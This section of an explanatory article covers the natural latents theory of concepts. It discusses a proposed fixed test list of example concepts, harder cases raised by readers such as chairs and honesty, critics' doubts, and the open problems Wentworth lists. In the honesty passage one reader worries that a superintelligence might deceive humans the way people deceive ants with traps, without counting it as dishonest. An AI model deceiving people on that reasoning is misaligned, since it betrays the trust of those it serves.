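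### Balls, dogs and monogamy

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, observes that Wentworth and Lorell keep illustrating the theory with physical examples such as gases, dogs, coins and trees. They very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although human values are the reason many people care about the theory. The essay proposes working through a fixed list of examples, much as programmers run the same tests on every version of their software. The list has balls in general and one ball called Bluey, oranges, a volume of gas, dogs in general and one dog called Fido, monogamy, and consciousness.

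Readers suggested harder cases. A rocking chair, a stool and an aeroplane seat have little in common physically except that one person can sit on each, so "chair" may depend on what people need. Honesty is an even harder case. Someone who sets an ant trap deceives the ants, but few people would call this dishonest, perhaps because we don't communicate with ants. The reader who raised this worries that a superintelligence might see its relationship with us in the same way. Another reader pointed out that "honest" implies that the behaviour is good, which may be why people hesitate to call a wartime ambush dishonest.

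None of these cases refutes the theory, since nobody has worked out whether they have natural latents. Some critics of the 2025 update expect that no single theory will cover these cases. One critic compares looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy.

Wentworth lists many unsolved problems. In the 2025 update, he describes natural latents as a first foothold and says that he and Lorell are looking for the next one. Natural latents help to identify which information matters at a distance, but are much less useful for working out how to represent it. They may show which variables belong in a law about gases or circuits, but not what the law is. He also doesn't know why so many technical descriptions take the form of boxes connected by lines, or how to generate realistic small-scale details from a large-scale summary.

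Wentworth considers the questions about minds even more open. Ideally, researchers would discover how training stores the structure of the world in a network, then use that knowledge to read the structure out without knowing in advance what to look for. He has some mathematical tools that may help, but he says none of them addresses the core of the problem.
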